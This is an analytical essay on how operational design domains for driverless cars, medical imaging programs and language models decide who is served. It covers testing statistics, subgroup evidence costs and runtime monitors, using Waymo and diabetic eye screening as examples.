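# Operational design domains and unequal access to AI: who is served when systems run only where they have been tested

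## What an operational design domain is, and three kinds of boundary

An operational design domain (ODD) is the stated set of conditions under which a system is designed to work. The term comes from driverless cars, where the conditions include roads, speeds and weather. Safety engineers have since proposed it for other kinds of artificial intelligence, because a program that reads medical images may work for some patients and fail for others, and a language model may write well in English but poorly in Hausa. Makers set these limits mainly for safety, and they test systems to find out where the limits should be. People whose street or language falls outside the limits may get a worse service than others, or none.

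Ruben Brunt lives just outside one such limit, in Solano County, California, where Waymo, Alphabet's driverless car company, does not offer rides. Brunt is 28, has had a rare eye disorder since birth and cannot drive. According to The Star's *Blind Waymo users revel in the joy of riding alone* (2026), he sometimes spends an hour getting to San Francisco just to ride in a Waymo taxi. The service suits him very well. On one trip he could not find the waiting car, so he pressed a button in the app and followed the melody the car played.

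### How driving standards define the domain

An operational design domain (ODD) consists of the "operating conditions under which a given driving automation system", or one of its features, "is specifically designed to function". This is the usual definition, and it comes from J3016, a document by the engineers' association SAE International. BSI's *Operational design domain (ODD)* (2023), a glossary entry from the British standards body, repeats it. According to a note in the entry, these conditions can include restrictions on weather, geography and time of day, and the presence or absence of certain kinds of traffic or road.

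The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) has turned that sentence into a classification. Its standard 34503, *Road Vehicles* (2023), sorts the conditions into three groups. Scenery elements stay in place, such as road types, lanes, junctions and signs. A drawbridge counts as scenery because it stays in the same place even when it opens and closes. Environmental conditions are weather, light, particles in the air and data connections. Dynamic elements move, and include other traffic and the vehicle itself. The standard is mainly for level 3 and level 4 cars, which drive themselves within limits. A level 5 car would have an unlimited ODD and could drive anywhere.

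ISO requires manufacturers to define an ODD precisely. Listing a broad condition includes everything within it, so an ODD that lists rainfall without a limit includes cloudbursts. If the car can handle only light rain, below 2.5 millimetres an hour, the ODD has to specify that limit. Conditions can also depend on one another. In one of ISO's examples, the top speed is 70 kilometres an hour in dry weather and 40 in rain. But ISO lets the manufacturer decide where to set the boundary, and the standard contains no basic test procedures for the conditions it lists. An ODD describes the conditions a car is designed to handle, and someone still has to show that the car can handle them.

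Written out, an ODD can be very short. Standardland's *ODD*, another glossary entry, has a vehicle that may drive only inside a fixed area, in daylight, at no more than 25 miles an hour. Its other example is a feature for slow freeway traffic in fair weather, on well-kept roads with good lane markings and no construction. Waymo's real ODD for California, which Waymo's *Statement and Map of Operational Design Domain* (2026) sets out, is far broader:

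| Condition | Inside the ODD | Outside the ODD |
|---|---|---|
| Roads | Freeways, highways, city streets, rural roads, parking lots, driveways | None named |
| Speed | All speed limits | None named |
| Weather | All rain and fog | Driverless trips when there is widespread snow or ice on the road |
| Time | Day and night | None named |
| Area | The area on a map that the state has approved | Everywhere else |

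The last row accounts for nearly all the exclusion. The snow limit matters little in San Francisco, and it is vaguer than ISO calls for, since Waymo gives no figure for "widespread". Approval of the ODD did not settle whether the cars were safe in every part of it, and the freeway entry soon went out of date. On 17 November 2026, Waymo had to take its cars off California freeways, according to KTVU's *Waymo ordered to stop driving on California freeways due to 'imminent hazard'* (2026). Waymo linked the stoppage to recent encounters with construction zones on Highway 101, a situation that the cautious glossary example rules out.

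None of ISO's three headings covers passengers. The classification treats people mostly as traffic, and it includes persons with disabilities as "vulnerable road users", whom a car must avoid hitting. Its lists can still favour some people over others. The more detailed conditions include the state of the lane markings (clear, blurred or missing), the road surface, the data connection and the language on road signs. A maker that requires clear lane markings and a strong data connection sets no rule about who may ride, but is likely to exclude districts whose councils cannot afford to repaint the markings.

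### The same idea outside driving

Medicine's version of an operational design domain is a device's indications for use, the part of its authorisation that specifies the condition, patients and users the device is for. For a program that looks for eye disease in photographs of the retina, the indications might specify adults with diabetes as the patients and family doctors as the users. Developers of language models set a looser boundary when they publish a list of supported languages, because a person who types in an unlisted language will often still get an answer.

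Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, went further and proposed defining ODDs for AI systems in general. Khlaaf argued that most auditors examine a model's general properties without asking where people will use it. A general model such as GPT-3 has so many possible uses that this approach makes its risks "intractable" to assess. Aviation regulators, by contrast, certify a particular aircraft design against particular requirements, and have no standard procedure for approving a "generic" vehicle. Khlaaf proposed that assessors likewise evaluate the risks of each intended use of a model separately. The models named in the paper are old now, but the argument does not depend on how capable a model is, and more capable models, if anything, have more uses to assess.

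The proposed ODD has five headings: the field of application, the people involved, the routes by which harm can arise (such as training data or the user interface), the organisation's assets, and protected characteristics, which include age, disability, health status, language, race and a dozen or so others. The last heading departs from the driving standards, because ISO's conditions describe a street and Khlaaf's also describe people. Khlaaf includes the list to make assessors look for harm to each group, and does not suggest excluding anyone. But once language or age is treated as a condition like rainfall, a developer who lacks evidence for a particular language or age group can declare those people outside the ODD.

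The railway industry has arrived at a similar proposal. In *Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, Lefebvre Renard, Lébé and colleagues (2026), all at the train maker Alstom, start from DIN DKE SPEC 99004, a 2025 specification that defines the ODD for AI systems in rail. They argue that all AI applications would benefit from the kind of requirements that already guide driverless cars. Their example is a program that finds defects in photographs of welds. Experts set limits on image brightness and allowed the part to be rotated by up to 30 degrees either way and to sit up to 5 millimetres out of place.

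These limits are very clear, and if a photo of a weld falls outside them, a factory worker can straighten the part and take the picture again. But a patient cannot change their age to fit the ODD, and a Hausa speaker can switch to English only if they know it. Lefebvre Renard and colleagues also note that when the inputs drift away from the training data and the model needs retraining, the ODD may need revising too, a process they call "costly and long". This expense affects everyone outside a boundary, because someone has to decide that including them is worth it.

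### Designed for, tested on, used by

The validated domain is the set of conditions for which there is test evidence that the system works well enough. It can be smaller than the ODD, which does not indicate how much evidence supports it. Waymo describes its technology as "highly transferable" to new places but still validates it in each new area before any car there drives without a human. A street can therefore be on the approved map before Waymo has validated its cars on it.

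Coverage, by contrast, is the share of a population that can use the system in practice. It depends on things that no test measures, such as who has bought the product.

An invented example shows how the terms differ. A company designs a program to find eye disease in retinal photographs of adults with diabetes, taken with camera A or camera B. So far it has tested the program only with camera A. One district has 10,000 adults with diabetes, and some of its clinics have bought the program.

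| Camera at the patient's clinic | Patients | In the ODD? | In the validated domain? | Patients whose clinic has the program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5,000 | Yes | Yes | 4,000 |
| B | 3,000 | Yes | No | 2,000 |
| Neither | 2,000 | No | No | 0 |

The ODD takes in 8,000 of these people and the validated domain 5,000. Coverage is 6,000 out of 10,000, or 60%. The covered group and the validated domain overlap, but neither contains the other. A third of the people who use the program are outside the evidence because their clinics have camera B, while 1,000 people for whom the program is known to work do not have it. High coverage can therefore include a good deal of untested use, and low coverage need not be due to a lack of testing.

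### Enforced, written and absent boundaries

Suppose the company decides to limit its program to camera A until it has tested camera B. It can do this in more than one way, and the method it chooses matters as much to patients as where it draws the boundary.

It could build an enforced boundary into the software, which would then reject every photograph from camera B. The best-known kind is the geofence, a line on a map that software prevents a vehicle or service from crossing. ISO wants makers to test that a car works inside its ODD and responds properly outside it, for example by rejecting an attempt to switch the system on. Location limits are easy to enforce because a car that has its position can check it against the map. Snow is harder because the car has to detect it first. An enforced boundary gives people outside it a clear answer and leaves no room for judgement.

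The company could instead print "for use with camera A only" in the instructions, which is a written boundary that users may ignore or never read. In the United States, a doctor may generally use an authorised device on a patient whom the indications for use do not cover. That freedom has some merit, because a doctor who has only camera B, and no eye specialist within a day's travel, may reasonably think an untested reading is better than none. But the risk falls on the patient rather than on the doctor who reads the label. Supported-language lists are usually written boundaries too, but the person at risk is often also the reader, if they ever see the list.

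The third option is an absent boundary, where the company sets no limit on where the system runs. The system answers everywhere, but its answers get worse as the inputs grow less like those in its tests, and nothing marks the point at which they stop being good enough. This is largely why Khlaaf objects to general models. Users may have no way to notice that the answers have become unreliable. A wrong answer in a low-resource language (one with little digital text or speech for training and testing, however many people speak it) can sound as confident as a right answer in English. An absent boundary is the most generous arrangement only if we count how many people get an answer, regardless of whether the answer is good.

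### Served well, served badly, not served

That count leaves out how well people are served. A potential user of an AI system may be served well, served badly or not served at all. If the system has no boundary, few people go unserved, but an unknown number are served badly. If the boundary is enforced, the system refuses people outside it. If the boundary is only written on a label, the result depends on what the label's readers do.

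If the eye-screening company enforces its limit, the 2,000 patients with camera B lose the program and coverage in the district falls from 60% to 40%. If the program misses half the disease in camera B's photographs, these patients were badly served, probably without knowing it, and the limit protects them from a false all-clear. But if the program reads both cameras' photographs equally well, the limit takes a good service away from them. Nobody can tell which is true until someone tests the program on camera B, and a narrow boundary excludes these patients in either case.

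Engineering practice tends to favour narrower domains. Under University of York guidance on autonomous vehicles, developers who cannot demonstrate enough safety within the defined conditions may need to restrict those conditions further. This is hard to dispute for a car that can kill a pedestrian, but it addresses only one kind of harm. A vehicle's safety case covers what the vehicle does where it runs, so a developer can strengthen the case by shrinking the domain, without accounting for the people who lose the service as a result.

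Those people still have to travel. Claire Stanley, a guide-dog user in Washington, DC, told the reporter who wrote about Brunt that getting Uber and Lyft drivers to pick her up at home was a "battle". In cities with driverless taxis, she and the dog get in without trouble. How much a person loses by being outside a boundary depends on their realistic alternative, the service they would get if the AI system were withheld, and Stanley's is a driver who may refuse her dog.

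### Boundaries that testing did not draw

A gap in the test evidence may not fully explain Brunt's missing taxi, because for about nine months one obstacle was legal. California's Department of Motor Vehicles added Solano County to Waymo's approved map in November 2025, but Waymo could not charge for driverless rides there until the California Public Utilities Commission also consented. The commission's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026) gave that consent on 14 August 2026 by approving the company's updated passenger safety plan.

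Logistics was the next constraint. eWeek's *Waymo Wins Approval for Wider Robotaxi Service Across California* reported that Waymo said the rollout would take time while it set up depots and charging. In Mass Transit's *Waymo announces huge expansion across Bay Area*, Scott Moura, who studies autonomous vehicles at the University of California, put more weight on performance and pointed out that a car that loses its data connection can get stuck in the road. Both may well be right, since a good connection is both infrastructure and a condition of safe driving. When Waymo (2026) listed its newest areas on 27 October, the Bay Area additions were in the south, while Solano is in the north-east.

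Companies also set boundaries for commercial reasons. When it opened a second pick-up point for Phoenix's airport, Waymo (2023) noted that the airport had handled more than 44 million passengers the year before and called it "a significant commercial opportunity". Few places offer as much business, however well the cars drive there. Security concerns can also change a boundary suddenly. In June 2025, according to Axios' *Waymo grows Bay Area and LA service zones* (2025), the company halted service during protests against President Trump in parts of San Francisco where its cars had been driving the week before.

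These reasons call for different remedies, and a map of the service area does not show which of them applies. More test driving will not give Solano County a depot, and it will not help some people who already live inside the service area. Sarah Funes, a South San Francisco resident who is partially blind and partially paralysed, told the same reporter that she would use nothing but Waymos "if they didn't cost almost three times as much". The article puts the average gap closer to 30%. *Waymo's Nevada Rollout Violates Accessibility Law, Disability Activist Claims* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports a complaint that the new service in Nevada breaks disability access law. Waymo says it plans to comply.

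## Why test evidence runs out first for small groups and rare conditions

When testing determines where a system may run, small groups are at a disadvantage. The number of tests a developer needs depends on how rarely the system may fail, not on how many people the result will help. A group of a thousand people therefore requires about as much evidence as a group of ten million, and its members are harder to find.

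### How many clean tests are enough

Suppose the eye-screening company from the earlier example starts testing its program on camera B, and wants to show that the program fails on fewer than 1% of photographs. It runs n photographs and sees no failures. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of such a clean run is (1 − p)ⁿ. The company wants this chance to be no more than 5% for a program right at the limit, so that a program that bad would get through by luck at most one time in twenty. That fixes the number of tests:

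(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p), which is about 3/p when p is small.

The shortcut 3/p is called the "rule of three". *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) describes its use in emergency medicine, where a doctor may want to know how common a complication could be when no patient has had it yet. For a 1% limit, the exact number of photographs is 299. *R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI systems, gives 29 trials without a failure for a 10% limit and 2,995 for a 0.1% limit.

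If the company wants the same assurance for a group that makes up 2% of patients, it still needs 299 photographs from that group. Recruiting patients at random, it would need about 14,950 on average to get them (299 divided by 0.02). To be 95% sure of getting 299, it should plan on about 16,400.

This is also the smallest possible test, because it allows no mistakes. If the program fails once, the company needs 473 photographs instead of 299. Even a program with a true failure rate of 0.5%, half the limit, has only a 22% chance of getting through 299 photographs without a mistake. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (Wiesbrock, 2026) gives a formula for a fairer test. To pass that program 80% of the time, and a program right at the limit only 5% of the time, the company needs about 2,000 photographs from the group. For the 2% group, this means recruiting about 100,000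 patients at random.

*R-BED* points out that the formula also assumes the test cases are independent and come from the conditions in which people will use the system. Ten photographs of the same eye are not independent, so they can't be counted as ten tests. If the 299 people tested from a small group all come from one well-lit clinic, the result may not hold for the rest of the group.

A test can look reassuring only because it was short. *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026), a study of how AI models behave when their tools occasionally break, includes an example. The experimenters scheduled the breakdowns at random, and at the three lowest rates no breakdowns occurred in any of 90 experimental cells. On a graph this looked like the sudden change in behaviour they had predicted, but they had run too few trials. Similarly, in a table of results by subgroup, a zero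 beside a small group may only mean that the testers ran very few tests on that group.

### Driving: 275 million miles

*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND report by Kalra and Paddock, applied the same formula to driverless cars, counting each mile as a test. Crashes in the United States killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles in 2013, so a fleet would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that its death rate was no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. Google's fleet, which later became Waymo, had driven about 1.3 million miles.

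Kalra and Paddock also worked out what it would take to measure a fleet's failure rate, or to show that it beats human drivers by a modest margin:

| What the miles have to show, with 95% confidence | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate no higher than the human one, if there are no failures | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
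| Rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Rate 20% better than the human one (80% chance of detecting it) | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

They concluded that, at least for deaths and injuries, companies could not prove their cars safe by test-driving them before release.

Fleets have since driven far more than anyone could in 2016. By the end of June 2026, Waymo had covered 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel in five metropolitan areas. At more than 4 million miles a week, it would have passed 275 million within days. That minimum applies only if the fleet's crashes have killed nobody, and a single death raises it to about 435 million. It also depends on the human fatality rate, which has moved between about 1.1 and 1.4 deaths per 100 million miles since 2014, according to *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026). That range puts the minimum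 for a fleet with no deaths at 214 to 272 million miles. Waymo says it has not driven enough to compare fatality rates.

The evidence on injuries is much stronger, because injuries are more common and the gap is far wider than 20%. Waymo reports 82% fewer crashes with any injury than human drivers would have had on the same streets, and 95% fewer with a serious or fatal one. An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), found that Waymo's cars had 68% fewer crashes of the kind people report to the police, over about 50 million miles. The institute could not make the same calculation for other companies because they do not publish their mileage. In January 2026 the journalist David Zipper published an article titled *We Still Don't Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers*. That is still true of deaths,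 but it is hard to maintain about injuries in the cities where Waymo has driven most.

Waymo gathered these miles by running a taxi service, so the proof came after the release, as Kalra and Paddock had expected. They had recommended pilot studies and regulations that would change as evidence accumulated.

The total also shrinks quickly when it is split up by city. Waymo lists a 100% reduction in serious crashes for Atlanta, where its cars have had none in 8.6 million miles. Human drivers there have about 0.22 per million miles, so an average human fleet would have had about two over the same distance, with a 15% chance of none. Zero crashes in Atlanta is therefore encouraging, but it is weak evidence on its own. Austin, with 21 million miles and a human rate of 0.17 per million, just passes the test. Small samples can also make the cars look worse than they are. When IIHS looked at Austin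 using earlier data, Waymo's crash rate came out 4% higher than the human rate.

Test evidence is also limited for rare conditions. None of the five areas gets much snow, so Waymo's data include almost no driving in it, and Waymo leaves freeways out of the comparison because it has driven too few miles on them. Even when the cars do encounter a condition, the data may show little about how safely they handle it. If one mile in a hundred were in dense fog, Waymo would have about 2.7 million foggy miles. Even with no serious crashes in those miles, the data could rule out only a serious-crash rate more than five times the human average.

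Track tests and simulation can speed up safety testing, especially when a system is bad. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, used both to test Autoware.Universe, an open-source driving system. It showed 6 of the 14 driving skills they tested and crashed about once every 330 miles, roughly a thousand times as often as a human driver. A crash rate that high can be detected in far fewer than 275 million miles. But to show that a good system is safe, the simulation has to include the situations in which it would fail, and these are hardest to model in places where nobody has driven.

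### What an average hides

So far each test has had one result for everyone. Wiesbrock shows how misleading this can be with a program that tells dogs from cats. It recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. Two careful testers each try it on 1,000 pictures, and they report different results because they chose different animals:

| | Dogs | Cats | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| First tester | 100 | 900 | 94% |
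| Second tester | 900 | 100 | 86% |
| Mix found in Germany | 429 | 571 | 90.7% |

Neither tester made a mistake. If the customer wants 90% accuracy in Germany, the program is good enough, but the second tester would have rejected it. Wiesbrock proposes attaching probabilities to the ODD, so that it describes how often each condition occurs as well as which conditions are allowed. Testers can then draw their cases in those proportions, or reweight old results to match.

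Reweighting takes little work, but it adds no evidence. The first tester can recover the German figure of 90.7%, but nearly half of that figure then depends on only 100 dogs. The margin of error is about 3.1 percentage points, compared with about 1.8 for a random sample of 1,000. If the tester had photographed no dogs, reweighting could not have helped.

A system can meet an overall safety limit and still be much more likely to fail one group. In another of Wiesbrock's hypothetical examples, a train has to detect people on the track and may miss at most one in 100 million. It misses light-skinned people once in 10 billion cases and dark-skinned people twice in 100 million. If the population is evenly split, the overall rate is 1.005 in 100 million, which roughly meets the limit. Yet the system is 200 times as likely to miss someone with dark skin, and testers would not find this difference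 unless they recorded skin colour. In 300 million random encounters, it would miss about three people, almost certainly all dark-skinned.

Wiesbrock argues that the system should have to meet the limit for each group separately. This is plainly right for a system that decides whether a train brakes, but it requires far more testing. By the rule of three, the tester needs about 300 million cases without a failure for each group, rather than 300 million in total to test the average. Wiesbrock recommends using simulation to generate this many cases, so the simulated people have to be realistic for every skin colour.

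### When attributes combine

Skin colour is only one attribute, and a system that works for women and for old people may still fail old women. Each yes-or-no attribute doubles the number of combinations, so ten attributes make 1,024. *Bounding and Approximating Intersectional Fairness through Marginal Fairness* (2022) notes that a dataset is then very likely to have too few people in at least one combination.

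A tester who could get as many cases as needed for each of the 1,024 cells would need 299 per cell, or about 306,000 in total, to test each one separately for a failure rate below 1%. But a cell where the system is right at that limit would still have a 5% chance of passing by luck, so dozens of bad cells could pass. To have 95% confidence in all the results at once, the tester has to split the 5% between the cells. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) sets out this approach for several error limits at once. Here it raises the requirement to 988 cases per cell, or about a million in total.

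Real datasets can contain very few people from small groups. *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups* (Herlihy, Truong and colleagues, 2024) used records of 5,000 diabetes patients. Of the 2,689 women, 620 were over 80, and only 6 of those were Hispanic. If a program made no mistakes on these six, its true failure rate for Hispanic women over 80 could still be as high as 39%, at 95% confidence. Showing that the rate is below 1% would take 299 cases without a mistake, and finding that many would take about 249,000 patients if the group were equally rare among them. Gender, age and ethnicity alone produced 32 groups, nearly half with fewer than 25 people. Some groups are missing entirely. *Fairness Sample Complexity and the Case for Human Intervention* (2019) found no single women in a widely used German credit dataset.

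Testers often leave such groups out or merge them into "other", which hides the problem. Herlihy and colleagues instead share information between groups. Their method fits a regression in which a group's result depends on its age band, gender, ethnicity and the combinations of these. The estimate for a combination follows its own data when there is plenty, but is pulled towards what the other groups would suggest when there is little. The estimate for the six Hispanic women therefore also draws on data from other women, other people over 80 and other Hispanic patients. In their experiments, this method was considerably more accurate than estimating each group separately, especially for small groups.

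The method works well if the program's mistakes depend mostly on age, with a little added for gender, but its estimates are biased when a problem is specific to one small group. If something goes wrong only for Hispanic women over 80, six cases are too few to show it, and the regression will tend to smooth it away. Synthetic data has a similar weakness. *Can You Rely on Your Model Evaluation?* (2023) estimated performance for sparse subgroups more accurately with generated test data than with the real test data alone. But if a generator has learned from only six women in a group, its data can't reliably show how the program would perform on others in that group who differ from them.

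*Multi-Group Fairness Evaluation via Conditional Value-at-Risk Testing* (Monteiro Paes, Suresh and colleagues, 2023) proves that any reliable test for the largest gap between one group's result and the average needs a random sample that grows in proportion to the number of groups. Ten yes-or-no attributes define 1,024 groups, and an eleventh doubles both the number of groups and the sample needed. One of the paper's two workarounds is to test the average gap across a slice of the worst-served groups instead of the single largest gap. The sample then grows at most with the square root of the number of groups, which is 32 for 1,024 groups, but the test can still miss a very small group that is badly served.

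Their other solution is to choose whom to test. If the tester can call on at least two people from any group, the required sample size no longer depends on the number of groups, although it rises steeply as the gap to be detected gets smaller (halving the gap takes about 16 times as many cases). This seems the more useful result for anyone trying to widen a domain, because it favors finding people from particular groups over collecting more data at random. But the relaxed test only checks whether gaps exist across the groups. Showing that the system is safe for one particular group still requires enough cases from that group.

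Some failures are of types the tester has not thought of. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) gives a method for setting an upper limit on the chance that the next use will produce a type of failure not yet seen in testing. This limit helps testers decide when to stop, but because it is a total, it does not show whether the remaining failures are spread evenly or fall mostly on people who were rare in the sample.

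### The cost per person served

A developer deciding whether to include a group has to consider the cost per person who gains. In a hypothetical country with a million patients, each test case costs $100 for the photograph and an expert's reading, and each group needs 299 clean cases.

| Group's share of patients | People in the group | Cost per person, random recruitment | Cost per person, targeted recruitment |
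|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 500,000 | $0.12 | $0.06 |
| 2% | 20,000 | $75 | $1.50 |
| 0.12% (the share of Hispanic women over 80 above) | 1,200 | $20,800 | $25 |

Random recruitment makes testing especially expensive for small groups, because the company has to search through more people to find each member and then has fewer members to spread the cost over. Testing a group 25 times smaller costs 625 times as much per member with random recruitment, but only 25 times as much with targeted recruitment. The random figures overstate the problem a little, since one large sample can serve several groups at once, and the targeted figures leave out the cost of finding people. Still, the difference is so large that how a company recruits may matter more than how much it spends. A health service could easily afford $25 per member for the smallest group, but a company that charges a few dollars per reading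 may still decide that the testing is not worth it.

Small towns face the same problem as small groups, because much of the work of validating Waymo's cars in a new area is the same however many people live there. Between February and August 2026, the company carried nearly 150,000 riders in Dallas and more than 100,000 in Houston. If validating a city or town cost $10 million (an invented figure), that would be about $67 per rider in Dallas, $100 in Houston, and $2,000 in a town with 5,000 riders. The town's streets may be easier to drive on, but validating them would have to cost about one-thirtieth as much as in Dallas to match the cost per rider there.

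### How deployment cheapens the next improvement

Once a service is running, its customers pay for much of the evidence. Each Waymo taxi trip in Phoenix produces a fare and a record of how the car drove. The company can use these records to find mistakes, correct them and check whether the corrections worked. As the service improves, more people use it, and the next round of evidence arrives sooner. Waymo's fleet drives 4 million miles a week, so it covers 275 million miles in about 16 months. Kalra and Paddock's hypothetical test fleet would have needed 12.5 years to drive as far.

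People outside the boundary add nothing to these records. Solano County, where Brunt lives, supplies no paid rides, so any evidence about its roads has to come from test drives that the company funds. The data are also uneven inside the boundary. Waymo notes that the mix of driving largely reflects where customers want to go, so neighbourhoods where people order few taxis get less testing.

People outside the domain also benefit from testing inside it, because a driving system trained in Phoenix to allow for a child behind a parked van will do the same in Houston. Waymo's network has grown to more than ten cities. In July 2026 the company was preparing to start driverless trips in Denver, where it could collect the snow data it lacks if its cars drive in winter snow. How far the loop widens the domain depends on how much of the evidence from one city applies in others. If most of it does,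 each new city should need less testing than the last; otherwise, places already in the domain will keep pulling further ahead.

Using a system produces test evidence only if someone finds out whether it was right. A car crash is usually obvious, but a missed eye disease may not be discovered for years, and then perhaps at a different hospital. A clinic that follows up its patients can use each reading as a test case, but one that cannot afford follow-up may run the same program on thousands of people and learn almost nothing about how well it works for them. Similarly, a language model developer with few fluent speakers of a language to check the answers cannot learn much from conversations in that language, however many there are.

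## How a system is kept inside its domain while it runs

Once a developer has set a boundary, something has to check each trip, patient or question against it. These checks can mistakenly let through a case that the system cannot handle, or turn away someone it would have served well. Both mistakes can affect some groups more than others, even when the boundary itself treats them alike.

### Bringing a car to a stop

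A limit on weather or road conditions, unlike a geofence, requires a monitor that can detect those conditions. *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* (2025) sets out the steps for a driverless truck that runs between depots. The truck has to measure the conditions correctly, compare them with those its ODD allows, detect that it has left the ODD, and stop safely.

SAE's J3016 calls the end of this process a minimal risk condition, a "stable, stopped condition" that makes a crash less likely when a trip cannot or should not continue. The minimal risk manoeuvre is the drive that gets the vehicle there, perhaps across two lanes to the hard shoulder. *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* suggests recording how often a triggered manoeuvre ends in a minimal risk condition. A car may not need to stop if it detects the limit early enough. *From Safety-Driven Redundancy to Value-Driven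 Architecture* (2026) describes monitors that detect an approaching limit and restrict how the car drives before normal driving becomes unsafe.

A stopped car can still be dangerous. *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (2026) points out that a minimal risk condition is not a safe state if the remaining risk is higher than people accept. A stopped car can also hold up traffic. Campbell (2026) reported in *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* that several Waymo cars could not get through flooded streets in San Francisco on 18 November 2026 and caused traffic jams. Waymo's California ODD includes all rain, so a car could meet every stated condition and still reach a street it could not handle.

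Waymo paused its service that day. Five days later it closed the whole Bay Area service before the next storm, according to ABC News' *Waymo pausing service in San Francisco Bay Area* (2026). City officials had asked people to avoid nonessential travel, so the pause is easy to defend, but it also stopped trips on streets that would never have flooded. California's freeway ban is similarly broad, since it includes freeways without roadworks. ABC News reported that the ban followed incidents in which three Waymo cars entered an active construction zone and another tried to pass police vehicles forming a blockade. When a car cannot reliably detect a condition, the company or the regulator has to base the boundary on something easier to check, such as a type of road or a date. This makes the service safer, but people lose many trips that the car could have managed.

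### Checks by staff and by the camera

Medical programs often rely on staff to keep them inside their domain. *Mitigation of AI adoption bias through an improved autonomous AI system* reports a trial of a program that checks for diabetic eye disease in primary care. The 626 participants had diabetes and no known diabetic eye disease, and the clinics photographed their eyes with one model of handheld camera. To stay within those conditions, a clinic has to check each patient's diagnosis and history and use the same model of camera. The checks take little time if the records are good, but staff may miss an earlier diagnosis of diabetic eye disease that is on file at a different hospital.

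Even an eligible patient may not get a result, because the photograph has to be clear enough to read. In the studies that *Barriers and Enablers Influencing the Implementation of Artificial Intelligence for Diabetic Retinopathy* reviewed, between 3% and 24% of images were ungradable, partly because of cataracts and small pupils. In one study the program rejected 36% of images and the ophthalmologist only 16%, so the program rejected at least a fifth of all images even though the ophthalmologist could read them. Cataracts become more common with age, so a rule about image quality probably excludes older patients more often, even though age is not one of its criteria.

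Better software would not solve all of this. *Real-world evaluation of smartphone-based artificial intelligence to screen for diabetic retinopathy* found that a human grader could not read the images of at least one eye in 72 of 587 people in Dominica (12%).

### Recognising the language

A chatbot could enforce its list of supported languages by identifying the language of each message before answering. *CommonLID* (Ortiz Suarez, Burchell and colleagues, 2026) tested eight language identifiers on ordinary web text. Volunteers, mostly researchers who speak the languages, labelled 373,230 lines in 109 language varieties. The team scored each identifier by F1, which is 100 for a perfect identifier and falls when it misses text in a language or labels other text as that language.

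GlotLID, the language identifier with the widest coverage, scored 96.5 on clean, professionally translated sentences and 68.6 on the web text, counting only languages it supports. Scores on the web text ranged from 44 to 79 across all eight identifiers. These lines of web text averaged 215 characters, and chat messages are often shorter, so identifying their language is probably even harder.

An identifier also cannot correctly label a language it has never learned. If it mistakes a message in that language for one in a supported language, the message passes the check and the chatbot answers, although its developer never meant it to. General language models do not solve this problem. OpenAI's GPT-5, a 2025 model, scored 91.8 on 76 widely supported languages, compared with 93.5 for GlotLID. On African languages, GPT-5 scored 66.6 and GlotLID scored 90.6.

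### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

An out-of-distribution input is one unlike the data on which a system was trained or tested. Such an input can occur even when every stated operating condition is met. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026), which deals with landing aircraft by camera, notes that the limits engineers write down do not always match the range of the training data. For example, a runway can look unlike any in the training data even when the weather is within the permitted limits.

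Detectors for out-of-scope inputs do well when those inputs are plainly different from ordinary ones. *Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Shifts in Chest X-ray Imaging* (Karimi, Farnia and Bae, 2025) describes a detector that catches chest X-rays taken from the side when a program expects them from the front. It was right 97.5% of the time. *Implementing trust in non-small cell lung cancer diagnosis* reports an AUROC of 0.960 for separating pathology slides outside a program's scope from ordinary ones, so a randomly chosen out-of-scope slide has a 96% chance of getting a higher warning score than a randomly chosen ordinary slide (guessing would give 50%). But the researchers assembled the out-of-scope slides for the test, and a hospital's difficult cases may be less distinctive.

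*A Real-World Evaluation of Failure Detection for Liver CT Segmentation* (Bennett, Woodland and colleagues, 2026) tested six failure detectors on a program that a cancer hospital was already using to outline the liver on CT scans. Three readers judged the outlines for 400 patients and found 13 that needed major editing.

| Detector | Failures caught, out of 13 | False alarms among the 387 good scans |
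|---|---|---|
| Highest predicted probability | 7 | 20% |
| Energy score | 4 | 15% |
| Temperature-scaled probability | 2 | 4% |
| Variation between five versions of the model | 10 | 37% |
| Overlap between the five versions' outlines | 11 | 23% |
| Agreement of the outlines' surfaces to within 2 mm | 13 | 12% |

The first three methods use the confidence of a single output, and each missed nearly half the failures or more. The others compare five versions of the program, each trained on a different portion of the data. If the five draw the edge of the liver in different places, the outline is probably unreliable. The best of these methods also caught all 5 failures among 100 patients scanned at outside sites, but its false alarm rate there rose to 23%.

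These results are good, but 18 failures are very few. A detector that catches 18 out of 18 could still be missing up to 15% of failures, at 95% confidence. The paper's interval for this detector runs from 100% to 100% because it comes from resampling the data, and resampling a set with no misses can never produce a miss. Bennett and colleagues also note that a hospital needs examples of failures from its own patients to set the alarm threshold, and may need new ones after each update, which small clinics will struggle to collect.

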